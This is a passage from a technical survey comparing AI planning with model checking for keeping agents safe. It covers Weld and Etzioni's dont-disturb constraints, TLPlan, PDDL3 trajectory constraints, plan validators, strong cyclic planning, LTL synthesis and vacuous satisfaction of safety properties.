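Weld and Etzioni's planner works backwards from the goal. When it considers adding an action, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint protects P ∨ Q and the effect is ¬P, that condition is ¬Q, because making P false breaks the constraint only if Q is also false. Each comparison takes time O(ec), where e is the number of basic statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint, written in a standard form. Checking for harm therefore takes polynomial time, though the search for a whole plan can still take exponential time.

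If the effect could break the constraint, the planner has four options:

- *Disavow* the threat. If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner adds the action unchanged.
- *Confront* it. If the effect occurs only under some condition S, the planner adds ¬S as a subgoal for the moment when the agent acts. For example, copying a file may overwrite another with the same name, so the planner first ensures that no such file exists.
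- *Evade* it. The planner ensures that another part of the constraint will be true after the action, so that the effect does no harm. To do this, it works out what has to be true beforehand and adds that as a subgoal.
- *Refuse* the action and look for another way to achieve the subgoal.

In the paper's example, the planner considers deleting paper.tex to free disk space. The deletion would break the constraint because the file isn't on tape. The planner can't disavow the threat, since the file exists at the start, and can't confront it, since the deletion has no condition attached. It must evade the threat by archiving the file or refuse to delete it.

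The rule for disavowal has a gap. Suppose the owner also wants a blank tape. The planner archives the paper to tape, deletes it from the disk, and then considers erasing the tape, which would destroy the only copy. The effect "not on tape" was already true of the paper in the initial state, so the rule as worded allows the erasure. The finished plan violates the definition of dont-disturb. A sound rule would allow the action only if the whole constraint was already false for that file at the start. Weld and Etzioni use this test for their other constraint, restore.

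### Safety before orders, orders before tidiness

Restore(C) allows the agent to make C false temporarily. With restore(compressed(f)), for instance, an agent may decompress a file to print it but should compress it again before finishing. For a goal G and a plan of n actions, the definition requires for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The last part makes an exception when the goal itself requires C to be false.

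The dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders, so if the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse. The restore constraint gives way to orders, because Weld and Etzioni assume that a user would rather have a command carried out untidily than not at all.

The planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness, then adds a cleanup goal for each mess, and abandons any cleanup goal that it can't achieve. This can leave an avoidable mess if two actions would achieve the goal and the planner has already chosen the one that makes a mess nothing can clean up. Letting the planner revise its earlier choices could fix this, but it might then have to search every way of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni had not met the problem in the cases they investigated, and they say this is partly because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

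Their answer to the fourth question is only a sketch. A constraint could name the agents it applies to, so that a program would also try to stop Sam from deleting files, or to clean up after Sam. But without information about Sam's goals, the program might tidy up while Sam is still working. It might also keep searching for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

### The advantage of planning with the constraint

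The strongest argument for this approach is that the planner looks for a plan that is both safe and achieves the goal. A checker can reject the plan that deletes the paper, but the owner still won't know whether a safe plan exists. Weld and Etzioni's planner can find one by inserting an archive step, using the same search it uses for any other subgoal.

Checking each action as the planner adds it can also save a lot of work. Suppose a disk holds 20 old files of equal size, 10 of them are backed up on tape, and the agent has to delete five without making new backups. There are 15,504 ways to choose five files, and only 252 of them are safe. A planner that proposed choices at random and sent each one to a checker would produce about 60 rejected plans, on average, before a safe one. A planner that tests each deletion rejects a file without a backup before it builds the rest of the plan. Sending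 the checker's counterexamples back to the first planner would greatly reduce the number of attempts, but that planner would then also be using the prohibition to guide its search.

The saving isn't guaranteed. Weld and Etzioni point out that refusing actions leaves fewer options at each step, which may speed up planning, but it may also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan or run forever.

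### What the planner has to know

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state and is the only cause of change. They also assume that each action is an indivisible step with completely predictable effects, and that its description lists every fact the action changes. For example, archiving a file protects it only if the tape works and nobody else erases it.

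They describe their constraints as an illustration of the technical problems and don't claim to have found the right way to formalise harm. The questions they leave open include how to weigh one harm against another without heavy computation, how to limit the resources an agent uses up, and, most importantly in their view, how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

In a further objection, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for learning agents, calls writing the constraints by hand labour-intensive, brittle and unlikely to scale or generalise well. The designer has to think of the vase in advance, and the planner's model must be able to represent a broken vase. Klassen and colleagues note that models written by hand for one task often lack the necessary symbols. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues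 that incomplete goals may become an important issue for future planners of this type.

One alternative is to minimise side effects in general. Klassen and colleagues add bookkeeping actions to the planning problem that assign a cost to each side effect, so an ordinary cost-minimising planner finds the plan with the fewest. But the fewest changes may not be the least harmful ones. In one test, this method reduced the number of changed facts outside the goal from six to two, but the new plan made another agent's goal unreachable, while the ordinary plan had not. They therefore also tried giving the planner a list of goals that other agents might have and penalising plans that made those goals unreachable. Ordinary plans blocked at least one listed goal in five of the 12 test problems, and the new plans did so in only one. However, planning time rose from at most half a second to between 14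 and 97 seconds, and someone has to supply the list. Dont-disturb is a better fit when the owner knows exactly what to protect, such as files without a backup.

### Temporal formulas in TLPlan

A dont-disturb constraint applies to single states, so by itself it can't require one thing to happen before another. Bacchus and Kabanza's planner, TLPlan, accepts a formula in a version of LTL that can also refer to particular objects and to the goal. It avoids the difficulty that led Weld and Etzioni to reject temporal logic, because it evaluates the formula only on the sequences its search generates and doesn't try to prove anything about all possible sequences.

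TLPlan searches forwards from the initial state and attaches a formula to each state, describing what the rest of the plan must satisfy. A procedure called *progression* computes the formula for the next state:

- □f becomes "the progression of f, and □f".
- ◇f becomes "the progression of f, or ◇f".
- "next f" becomes f.
- A statement without temporal operators becomes true or false, depending on the current state.

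The formula □(unlocked → next locked) allows a door to stay unlocked for only one state at a time. If the door is unlocked now, the next state must satisfy both "locked" and the original formula; if it is locked now, the next state must satisfy only the original formula. When progression produces "false", no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the planner abandons that sequence and all its extensions. Except for formulas about many objects, progression takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

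Bacchus and Kabanza used formulas in their planner, TLPlan, to make planning faster. In the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, the formulas keep the planner from dismantling a stack that already fits the goal or building on one that doesn't. At the time, other planners could handle no more than about 11 or 12 blocks. The University of Toronto reports that, with enough advice of this kind, TLPlan can be orders of magnitude faster than planners without it.

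A planner must check a formula more strictly when it expresses a prohibition than when it gives advice. The published algorithm tests whether a state satisfies the goal before it progresses the formula through that state, so it never evaluates the formula in the final state. On the full disk, *delete* achieves the goal in one step, and the algorithm would return that plan even when given the formula □(the paper is on disk or on tape), which the final state violates. This does no harm when the formula is only meant to steer the search, but to enforce a prohibition, the planner has to check the final state as well.

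Liveness properties are harder for TLPlan. A partial plan may use up a resource that it needs later to satisfy ◇p, but progression can't detect this because it checks only the current state, not what is still possible. Progression also doesn't determine whether the finished plan satisfies ◇p, so Bacchus and Kabanza describe a separate check that treats the last state as repeating forever, as Alpern and Schneider do. Bacchus and Kabanza also assume, like Weld and Etzioni, that only the agent changes the world.

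### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

PDDL3, a later version of the standard planning language, includes constraints on the whole sequence of states. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe operators such as these:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always p | p holds in every state |
| sometime p | p holds in at least one state |
| at-most-once p | p holds during at most one unbroken stretch |
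| sometime-before p q | if p holds, q held in an earlier state |
| sometime-after p q | if p holds, q holds then or later |
| always-within t p q | if p holds, q holds then or within time t |

The designer can put a constraint in the file that describes the actions, where it applies to every problem that uses those actions. Gerevini and Long give safety conditions and legal requirements as reasons to do this. The constraint "sometime-before (the paper is not on disk) (the paper is on tape)" requires a backup before the deletion but allows the agent to erase the tape afterwards. "Always (the paper is on disk or on tape)" also prevents the agent from erasing the tape once the paper is gone from the disk.

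PDDL3's constraints refer to states, not actions, so to restrict an action, the designer needs a fact that records it. The first version of PDDL3 also doesn't let the user put one temporal operator inside another, so it can't directly express "Once the alarm has sounded, the valve always stays shut." The designer can instead add a fact that records the alarm, much as Lamport added variables to programs.

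PDDL3 also allows soft constraints, called preferences, which a valid plan may violate for a penalty. They are unsuitable for strict prohibitions. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, the penalty for using a unit of fuel is ten times the penalty for violating a preference, so the best plan would violate the preference to save a single unit. A valid plan cannot violate a hard constraint, but such a constraint can make a problem unsolvable. If p is false in the initial state, no plan can satisfy "always p", whereas dont-disturb would not apply.

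*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) develops more efficient methods for the simplest kind of prohibition, a condition φ that must stay false throughout the plan. A planner that discards every state where φ holds may still waste time exploring states from which it can't reach the goal without making φ true. The paper's planner learns to recognise such states from dead ends it has already met. It also groups similar states and checks whether every path from a group to the goal makes φ true. In the paper's experiments, these methods often did better than simply discarding forbidden states, especially at proving that no acceptable plan exists. The owner can conclude from such a proof that the order and the prohibition conflict, but can't conclude this just because a planner has failed to find a plan.

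PDDL3 can represent some changes that the agent doesn't cause, but only if the designer lists them in advance with their times, so it can't represent a person who might erase the tape at any moment.

### Checking the planner's output independently

Building a constraint into a planner means the owner has to trust the planner, and the gap in the disavowal rule shows how a reasonable-looking rule can let a harmful plan through. A plan validator reduces this reliance by taking the problem and a finished plan, stepping through the actions one at a time, and checking every precondition and the goal. Checking an ordinary classical plan is much easier than finding one because the plan produces only one sequence of states.

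In *VAL* (2004), Howey, Long and Fox describe a validator that checked several thousand plans from the third International Planning Competition. They argue that a validator is useful even if a planner's developers have proved the planner correct, because the proof depends on the developers' own interpretation of PDDL. Later versions of VAL support PDDL3, according to King's College London. A validator tests the plan itself, however the planner produced it, so one that checks "always (the paper is on disk or on tape)" would catch the plan that erases the only copy.

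VAL can also check quantities that change continuously. For example, a battery that must stay above a minimum charge may dip below it during an action, even if the charge is high enough at the start and end. VAL therefore writes the charge as a function of time and determines whether it crosses the limit. It can do this only for some functions, so the 2004 paper restricts which equations a model may use. When a plan is invalid, VAL suggests repairs, which Howey and colleagues used to help human planners in a space operations project. Their *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events* extends validation to events that the agent doesn't cause. All these checks rely on the model's description of how the world changes.

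Validators can contain errors too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL could confuse two facts if their objects' names formed the same string when joined. It treated P(O, AOB) as P(OA, OB), so it could accept a plan whose preconditions were false. The competition problems had not revealed this bug. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their own validator and proved, with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that it accepts a plan exactly when the plan is valid under their definition of PDDL. The proof doesn't cover the part that reads the input files. The validator ran about as fast as VAL.

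Their validator handles only a fragment of PDDL, without trajectory constraints. However, a designer can still require that a condition φ always be false by adding ¬φ to the goal and to every action's preconditions. The fragment includes conditions built from "not", "and" and "or", so the verified validator could check a prohibition such as "never let the paper be missing from both disk and tape". Steinmetz and colleagues tested this translation and found that it often made planning inefficient, but a validator has only one plan to check.

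## How planning and model checking differ, and the case for treating them as one problem

### One behaviour or all of them

A planner searches for one behaviour that reaches the goal, whereas a model checker determines whether every behaviour satisfies the property. They can therefore produce opposite results for the same graph. In the file-clearing agent before its repair, the shortest route to Report is Scan, Delete, Report, so a planner that has Report as its goal and prefers short plans will return it. A model checker will reject the graph because the agent on that route deletes files before its first backup.

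At Scan, the planner picks between Backup and Delete, so a bad option does no harm as long as the planner avoids it, while the checker has to allow for either. If the owner adds the backup rule to the planner's goal, the planner can return Scan, Backup, Delete, Report, but the checker will keep rejecting the graph until someone removes the move from Scan to Delete.

This difference usually comes with several others. The planner's route ends at Report, while the agent in the checker's model goes back to Scan and starts again. Some faults, such as a missing backup in a later round, appear only in the endless version.

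A classical goal applies only to the final state, whereas a property can restrict the whole path. Both routes to Report satisfy the goal, so only a condition on the path can separate the safe route from the unsafe one. PDDL3 and TLPlan narrow this difference by adding path conditions to planning.

A projective plan also lists its actions in advance. The plan Scan, Backup, Delete, Report has no instruction for a failed deletion, while the reactive plan allows a retry.

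The outputs differ too, since a planner returns a plan and a checker returns a verdict. But a failed check also gives the user a sequence to trace, just as a plan does. When a planner reports that no plan exists, or a check succeeds, the user gets no such evidence and has to trust the search.

Finally, a model checker, like a plan validator, is independent of the program that produced the plan. When a planner has the prohibition built in, the assurance that the plan is safe comes from the same program that produced it.

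### Gordon's comparison with Weld and Etzioni

Gordon writes that this work differs from Weld and Etzioni's in using reactive instead of projective plans and in basing verification on the formal foundations of model checking. Gordon also notes that Weld and Etzioni's test of each new action resembles Inc_gen-I, one of Gordon's procedures, which reverifies a plan after learning has loosened the condition on one of its moves. Both start with a plan that has passed so far and test whether one change would make it unsafe.

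Gordon's two differences are fairly minor. Repeating the last state turns a projective plan into an automaton, and a dont-disturb constraint amounts to a set of invariance properties, so a model checker could test Weld and Etzioni's plans. The more important difference is how the two approaches respond to a failed test. Weld and Etzioni's planner can add a step, such as archiving the file first. Gordon's agents use the counterexample to choose a different change or to repair the plan, but Gordon leaves methods of repair to future research.

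### A counterexample as a plan

Suppose the owner asks a model checker to prove that the file-clearing agent never reaches Report (□¬Report). The claim is false, and the counterexample is a route to Report. To find a plan for any goal, the user models the agent's available actions, asks the checker to prove that the goal is unreachable, and uses the counterexample as the plan. If the proof succeeds, no plan exists.

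The order of the search affects which plan it returns. A breadth-first search tries all routes of one length before any longer ones, so it returns the shortest plan. A depth-first search may return a longer one.

The owner can include the prohibition in the same request. The formula

¬(◇Report ∧ ¬((¬Backup) U Delete))

means that no behaviour both reaches Report and obeys the backup rule. This claim is also false, and the shortest counterexample is Scan, Backup, Delete, Report, which is the safe plan. The checker has done what Weld and Etzioni designed a special planner to do, without any code of its own for handling threats.

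A planner can also check a safety property if its goal is to violate that property. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, describe work from 2009 in which Albarghouthi and colleagues translated a system into a planning model and gave a classical planner the negated safety property as its goal. Any plan the planner finds is a counterexample. If the planner searches exhaustively and finds none, the property holds.

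*Planning via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Traverso, 1997) turned this idea into a planner called MBP. It uses *symbolic* model checking, which represents a set of states with one Boolean formula and so can process many states in a single step. The planning procedure always terminates, either returning an optimal plan or reporting that none exists. *Planning as Model Checking* (Giunchiglia and Traverso, 2000) then presented the approach as a general paradigm. Berardi and De Giacomo, in a paper also titled *Planning Via Model Checking*, used the existing model checkers Spin and SMV to solve ordinary planning problems and compared them with dedicated planners.

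The approach has also been used in practice. *20 Years of Planning via Model Checking* (Traverso, 2015) lists applications that include safety-critical systems, business processes and the management of harbour facilities. *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) uses the model checker UPPAAL to plan missions for vehicles in an autonomous quarry. Its graph search is sound, meaning every plan it returns meets the requirements, and complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists. However, it couldn't handle large numbers of vehicles. A second method, based on learning, was also sound and could handle more vehicles, but it could miss plans that existed.

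### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

The safe plan above assumes that the deletion works at the first attempt, which depends on the disk rather than the agent. Planning researchers call a domain *nondeterministic* when an action can have several outcomes and nobody can tell in advance which will occur. In such a domain, a single route to the goal shows only that success is possible.

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan for such domains. To illustrate them, suppose an agent has to remove a file that another program may be using. It has these actions:

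| State | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Present | delete | Gone, or still Present |
| Present | force-delete | Gone, or Corrupted |
| Present | restart | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | delete | Gone |

The goal is Gone, and the agent has no way out of Corrupted.

- A *weak* plan reaches the goal in at least one possible execution. "Force-delete" is a weak plan, since it may work but may also corrupt the disk.
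- A *strong* plan reaches the goal in every possible execution. "Restart, then delete" is a strong plan.
- A *strong cyclic* plan may repeat steps, but however far an execution has gone, it can still continue to the goal. "Delete until the file is gone" is a strong cyclic plan.

Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, give the example of a robot that tries to pick up an object until it succeeds. The robot can loop forever only if every attempt fails, an exception they consider usually acceptable. The fairness assumption removed the same exception for the file-clearing agent.

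A model checker for the branching logic CTL can also test whether a plan is *strong cyclic*, because this requires that from every state the plan can reach, some path leads to the goal. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999) defined all three kinds of plan in temporal logic and gave an algorithm that returns a strong cyclic plan if one exists and otherwise reports failure.

These algorithms work backwards from the goal. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) explains them in terms of *preimages*. The strong preimage of a set of states contains every state in which some action is certain to lead into the set. The weak preimage contains every state in which some action might do so. A strong planner starts with the goal states and keeps adding strong preimages until the set includes the initial state. Starting from Gone, it first adds Unlocked,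 where "delete" always works, and then Present, where "restart" always leads to Unlocked. That gives the plan "restart, then delete".

Without the restart action, no strong preimage adds Present, because both remaining actions can fail there. A strong planner would report that no plan exists. A strong cyclic planner adds the weak preimage instead, but must check that no outcome leaves the states it has covered. "Delete" passes because its other outcome is staying in Present. "Force-delete" fails because it can lead to Corrupted. The planner therefore returns "delete until the file is gone". CTL model checkers compute sets of states backwards in much the same way.

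In practice, strong plans often don't exist. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) applied planning to a model that the software company SAP uses for business processes, and almost 75% of a very large sample of planning tasks had no strong plan. The paper therefore allows a plan to leave an outcome unhandled, but only if the goal can't be reached from that outcome. Such a plan meets a stricter standard than an ordinary weak plan, which can ignore any outcome as long as some route succeeds.

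Pistore and Vardi generalise the three kinds of plan to any LTL goal by imagining two players who take turns choosing the outcomes of the agent's actions. Player A wants the plan to fail, and player E wants it to succeed. If A chooses every outcome, only a strong plan succeeds, and if E chooses every outcome, a weak plan is enough. A strong cyclic plan succeeds if A chooses for a finite number of steps and E chooses from then on. They prove that, however many turns the players take, only eight arrangements differ for LTL goals in general, and only these three for goals that just require reaching a state.

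An owner may reasonably want different guarantees for the goal and the prohibition. The owner may accept a plan that removes the file only if the other program eventually releases it, but require that the plan never corrupt the disk. "Delete until the file is gone" meets both requirements, while "force-delete" is a valid weak plan for the goal but meets neither.

One definition of fairness assumes that an action's outcomes occur with fixed but possibly unknown probabilities. Another assumes that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) shows that the two definitions are equivalent for goals of reaching a state but not for temporal goals, which apply to whole paths, and that planning researchers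 had overlooked this difference. A claim that a plan will achieve a temporal goal "under fairness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the definition.

### Planning for temporal goals with automata

Planning and model checking are most alike in *Automata-Theoretic Approach to Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2000). De Giacomo and Vardi represent the world as a transition system and the goal as a Büchi automaton that accepts the sequences of states that satisfy the goal. In the simplest case, where the agent knows the initial state and each action has one predictable result, they search the product of the two for a reachable cycle through an accepting state. A plan exists exactly when there is such a cycle, and the plan consists of the path to the cycle followed by the cycle repeated forever.

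This is the same search that the model checker ran on the file-clearing agent. The checker combined the agent's plan with an automaton for ¬P, so finding a cycle meant that the plan could violate P. De Giacomo and Vardi instead combine the actions available to the agent with an automaton for the goal, so finding a cycle gives them a plan that achieves the goal.

They also compare the Büchi search with a naive planning algorithm, writing each as a three-line program. The naive planner looks for an initial state x and a goal state y, with a path from x to y. The Büchi search looks for an initial state x and an accepting state y, with a path from x to y and another from y back to itself. The only real difference is the path from y back to itself, which an ordinary plan also has if its last state repeats forever.

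Temporal goals include ordinary goals, dont-disturb and restore constraints, and goals that require an agent to keep working forever. Suppose the owner of the disk wants infinitely many reports and a fresh backup before the deletions in each round. If deletions always succeed, the search can return a plan that repeats Scan, Backup, Delete, Report forever. A planner can therefore produce an endless plan for a goal that restricts the whole path, so those two differences between planning and checking are matters of convention.

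The method can also handle an agent that doesn't know exactly where it starts. If there are k possible initial states, the product contains k copies of both the world and the goal automaton. A fixed sequence of actions has to work in every copy. A conditional plan reacts to what the agent observes, as Gordon's plans do, so the agent can choose different actions in different copies, but only after its observations have distinguished them. The construction therefore keeps track of which copies still look the same to the agent.

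### Reactive synthesis

In De Giacomo and Vardi's framework, actions have predictable results, even when the agent is unsure of the initial state. *Reactive synthesis* drops that restriction and builds a controller that satisfies its specification whatever the environment does. The logician Alonzo Church posed the general synthesis problem in 1957, and Pnueli and Rosner studied it for temporal logic in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989).

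Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards a Unified View of AI Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, define an LTL specification as a triple ⟨X, Y, φ⟩. The environment controls the variables in X, the system controls those in Y, and φ is a formula about both. In each turn the environment sets its variables first, and the system then sets its own. A strategy is a function

σ : (2^X)⁺ → 2^Y

which takes everything the environment has done so far and gives the system's next move. The strategy wins if φ holds for every infinite sequence of environment moves.

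For example, suppose the environment decides at each step whether a file is *locked*, and the agent decides whether to *try* deleting it. The specification ◇(try ∧ ¬locked) requires the deletion to succeed eventually. No strategy can guarantee this, because the environment can keep the file locked forever. If the specification requires a successful deletion only if the file is unlocked infinitely often, the strategy "always try" wins.

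A third specification, □(try ↔ next locked), shows why synthesis needs more than a suitable response to each possible future. It requires the agent to try exactly when the file will be locked at the next step. If we knew all the environment's moves in advance, we could write down a matching sequence of attempts. But no strategy can guarantee a match, because the agent has to act before it sees the environment's next move.

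Synthesis therefore combines planning and model checking, because it involves deciding whether some strategy exists such that all the resulting behaviours satisfy φ. The problem becomes planning if the environment has only one possible move at each step, and model checking if the strategy is already fixed. This is the strongest argument for treating planning and checking as one problem. Camacho and colleagues make the connection precise for nondeterministic domains by translating planning problems with LTL goals into two-player games and back. They point out that the two fields began with shared work on generating plans and programs by proving theorems, then separated as planning researchers concentrated on efficient algorithms for classical problems.

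Synthesis is harder partly because a strategy can depend only on moves already made. Automata built from LTL formulas are often nondeterministic. For example, the automaton for sequences with only finitely many 0s moves to its second state at some point after the last 0. In model checking, this choice causes no difficulty because the search is for one complete sequence, so the move can be placed after its last 0. In a game, the choice has to be made during play, when the environment's later moves could still produce another 0.

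De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, describe the resulting dilemma. If the agent makes the automaton's choice, it needs to foresee the future. If the environment makes it, the environment can always choose badly, so that the automaton rejects an execution that achieves the goal. Making the automaton deterministic first solves the problem but can increase the automaton's size exponentially, and the original automaton may already be exponentially larger than the formula.

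De Giacomo and Rubin use LTLf, which has the syntax of LTL but applies to finite sequences. This avoids some difficulties with infinite sequences, where deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL formula, so synthesis needs automata with a different acceptance condition. They combine the world with the deterministic automaton for the formula and work backwards from the accepting states. At each round they add every state from which some action leads into the set, whatever the environment does. This is the strong preimage again, so strong planning is synthesis for a particularly simple kind of goal.

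Temporal goals also require the agent to remember more. An agent following a strong plan for an ordinary goal can choose each action from the current state alone, but for an LTLf goal it may also have to remember what has already happened, such as whether it has made a backup. De Giacomo and Rubin prove that even the smallest successful strategy can need memory doubly exponential in the length of the goal.

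### Comparing the worst cases

The table compares how hard these problems are in the worst case. All the planning results assume a compact description in terms of facts and actions, not a list of every state.

| Problem | Worst-case complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | De Giacomo and Vardi |
| Planning for a Büchi goal, with predictable actions and a known initial state | PSPACE-complete | De Giacomo and Vardi |
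| The same, with several possible initial states | EXPSPACE-complete | De Giacomo and Vardi |
| LTL model checking | PSPACE-complete in the length of the requirement | Vardi |
| Strong planning for an ordinary goal | EXPTIME-complete | De Giacomo and Rubin |
| Strong planning for an LTLf goal | EXPTIME-complete in the domain, 2EXPTIME-complete in the goal | De Giacomo and Rubin |
| LTL synthesis | 2EXPTIME-complete | Camacho and colleagues |

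EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those it can solve with exponential memory. 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, 2ⁿ is 32, but 2 to the power 32 is more than four billion. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it provably needs more than polynomial memory. This makes it harder in the worst case than classical planning and LTL model checking, which need only polynomial memory.

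Classical planning and LTL model checking are both PSPACE-complete, but this is only weak evidence for treating them as one problem, because many unrelated problems are also PSPACE-complete and one can translate any of them into any other. De Giacomo and Vardi's result is better evidence because the same search solves both problems directly. They also show that temporal goals don't raise the complexity of planning in their setting. The increase to EXPSPACE comes from having several possible initial states.

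The doubly exponential time comes from the goal, not the description of the world, and goals are typically much shorter. De Giacomo and Rubin also note that making the automaton deterministic often doesn't enlarge it much. Camacho and colleagues identify useful restricted languages that avoid the worst case. In a nondeterministic domain, planning for goals in PDDL3's constraint language is in the same complexity class as planning for ordinary goals, so a rule such as "sometime-before (the paper is not on disk) (the paper is on tape)" doesn't lead to doubly exponential time. Neither does GR(1), a restricted form of LTL for which synthesis takes single exponential time.

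### Safety violations that never reach the goal

Some of the faults that a checker finds in a model may never matter if a planner uses the model only to find routes to a goal. Shrinah and Eder make this argument about a *planning domain model*, which describes the actions from which a planner builds its plans. In their example, a microwave oven must never enter an error state. Pressing "start" with the door open leads to an error, so an ordinary check fails. But if the goal is to heat food, a sound planner closes the door before starting the oven, because the error state doesn't lead to the goal.

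Shrinah and Eder find a similar case in earlier research. A planner had to schedule five activities that produced data, with a buffer that held only four blocks. A model checker returned a schedule that ran both of the data-consuming activities first, while the buffer was empty. The buffer was full after four blocks, so the fifth data-producing activity could never run. They argue that no sound planner would return this schedule, since it does not reach the goal. A designer who tries to remove such counterexamples may restrict the model unnecessarily and block useful plans.

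They therefore define a *valid planning counterexample* as a plan that violates the safety property, achieves the goal and is not redundant. A plan is redundant if part of it would achieve the goal without the rest. To find such counterexamples for a safety property p and a goal g, they ask the model checker to prove

¬(◇¬p ∧ ◇g),

and they change the model so that no action is possible after the goal has been achieved. The change is necessary because a planner stops at the goal, so a violation afterwards doesn't count.

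Shrinah and Eder tested this on a cave-diving problem with Spin and a planner called MIPS-XXL. A diver has to photograph an underwater location and return to the surface without ever being stranded without oxygen. They ran four checks:

1. With only the safety property, both tools found that a diver could enter with one tank, swim to the location and drown.
2. With the photograph as the goal, the diver took two tanks, got the photograph and then drowned.
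3. With the return to the surface added to the goal, Spin found a diver who completed the mission and drowned on a second dive.
4. When the model also stopped at the goal, neither tool found a violation.

The second check points to a weakness in the argument. Shrinah and Eder dismiss its counterexample because a legitimate goal would include the diver's return, but a user who forgets to include the return could get exactly that plan. Weld and Etzioni set out to solve this problem of goals that leave out something important. An ordinary check of the model would have revealed the danger, so the model can be called safe only for the complete goal.

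The method can still return some redundant plans. Suppose the goal is free space on the disk, the property is that the agent never wipes the tape, and the model has an action that wipes it. If the agent wipes the tape and then deletes a file, it violates the property and achieves the goal, so the checker reports a counterexample, even though deleting the file would have been enough. Stopping at the goal rules out unnecessary actions after the goal is achieved, but not before. This leads to false alarms, not missed violations, so a successful check is still valid for any planner that stops when it first achieves the goal.

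In the experiments, the extra condition sometimes reduced the number of states examined and sometimes increased it. One model had four variables with 32 values each, or about a million states. If a violation occurred before the goal, the new method examined more states than an ordinary check because it also had to find a route from the violation to the goal. In a second model with no violations, Spin examined fewer states because it could stop at the goal. But MIPS-XXL examined more states once the goal was more than three steps away, because the added constraint made its model more complicated.

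Shrinah and Eder acknowledge that their method verifies one goal at a time, which they consider reasonable because planners do the same. This suits a projective planner with a short list of known goals, but it is a poor fit for the file-clearing agent, which carries out its plan as written. If that agent goes from Scan to Delete, it causes damage whether or not it ever reaches Report.

### What the common framework leaves unchanged

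Even with one search algorithm for both tasks, the designer has to decide who controls each choice. The agent chooses whether to move from Scan to Backup or Delete, but the disk determines the result of a deletion. If the model treats that result as the agent's choice, the search may return a weak plan that appears to guarantee success. If the model treats the agent's choices as the environment's, the search may reject a task that the agent could do safely. A plain transition system shows only which moves are possible, not who controls them.

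A plan and a model checker's verdict still support different conclusions. Finding the plan Scan, Backup, Delete, Report proves that a safe route exists, but not that the agent will take it. To show that the agent will act safely, we must either ensure that it follows only that plan or check everything else it might do. A planner can stop at the first plan it finds, but a successful check must cover every reachable state, so state explosion is a particular problem for verification.

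When no strategy meets the whole specification, someone has to give up part of it. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) studies what a synthesis program should do when it can't guarantee all of its objectives together, and reports that a prototype scaled well with little extra overhead. This helps in choosing among ordinary tasks, but an owner would have to keep strict prohibitions off the list of objectives the program may drop.

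An independent check is also still worthwhile, because a synthesis program may have bugs, as the plan validator VAL did. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) therefore studies how hard it is to check the strategies that LTLf synthesis tools produce. Checking is PSPACE-complete for strategies that eventually stop and EXPSPACE-complete, which is exponentially harder, for those that run forever. Both kinds are equally hard to produce, so the paper recommends that synthesis tools produce strategies that stop.

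## Whether a plan kept safe still does its job

Defenders of planning object that an agent can pass a safety check by doing nothing. For example, an agent that never deletes files satisfies a rule against deleting them too early. A planner has to reach a goal, so an idle plan counts as a failure unless the goal is already true. Defenders of checking reply that the owner can express usefulness as a liveness property and verify it with the same model checker.

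### Vacuous success

The file-clearing agent in its final form makes a backup before its first deletion and writes a report after at most three attempts to delete. Without the move from Backup to Delete, it would scan the disk, make a backup and halt, because its plan would have no next move.

This plan never frees any space, yet it satisfies both of the owner's requirements. It deletes nothing before the first backup because it never deletes anything. For the same reason, it satisfies □(Delete → ◇Report). A requirement of the form "if p, then q" holds *vacuously* when p never occurs.

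An idle agent can satisfy the report requirement, even though it is a liveness property, because it requires a report only after a trigger. To rule out an idle agent, the owner needs a liveness property without a trigger, such as □◇Report, which means that the agent writes infinitely many reports. The intact plan satisfies this property because every cycle passes through Report. The broken plan violates it because its only behaviour, Scan followed by Backup forever, contains no report.

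This verdict relies on the convention that a halted run repeats its final state forever. Without it, a model checker could approve the broken plan for any requirement. A Büchi automaton accepts only infinite sequences, so a plan that always halts has an empty language, and the empty set is a subset of every L(P). A checker must either repeat the final state or search for deadlocks separately.

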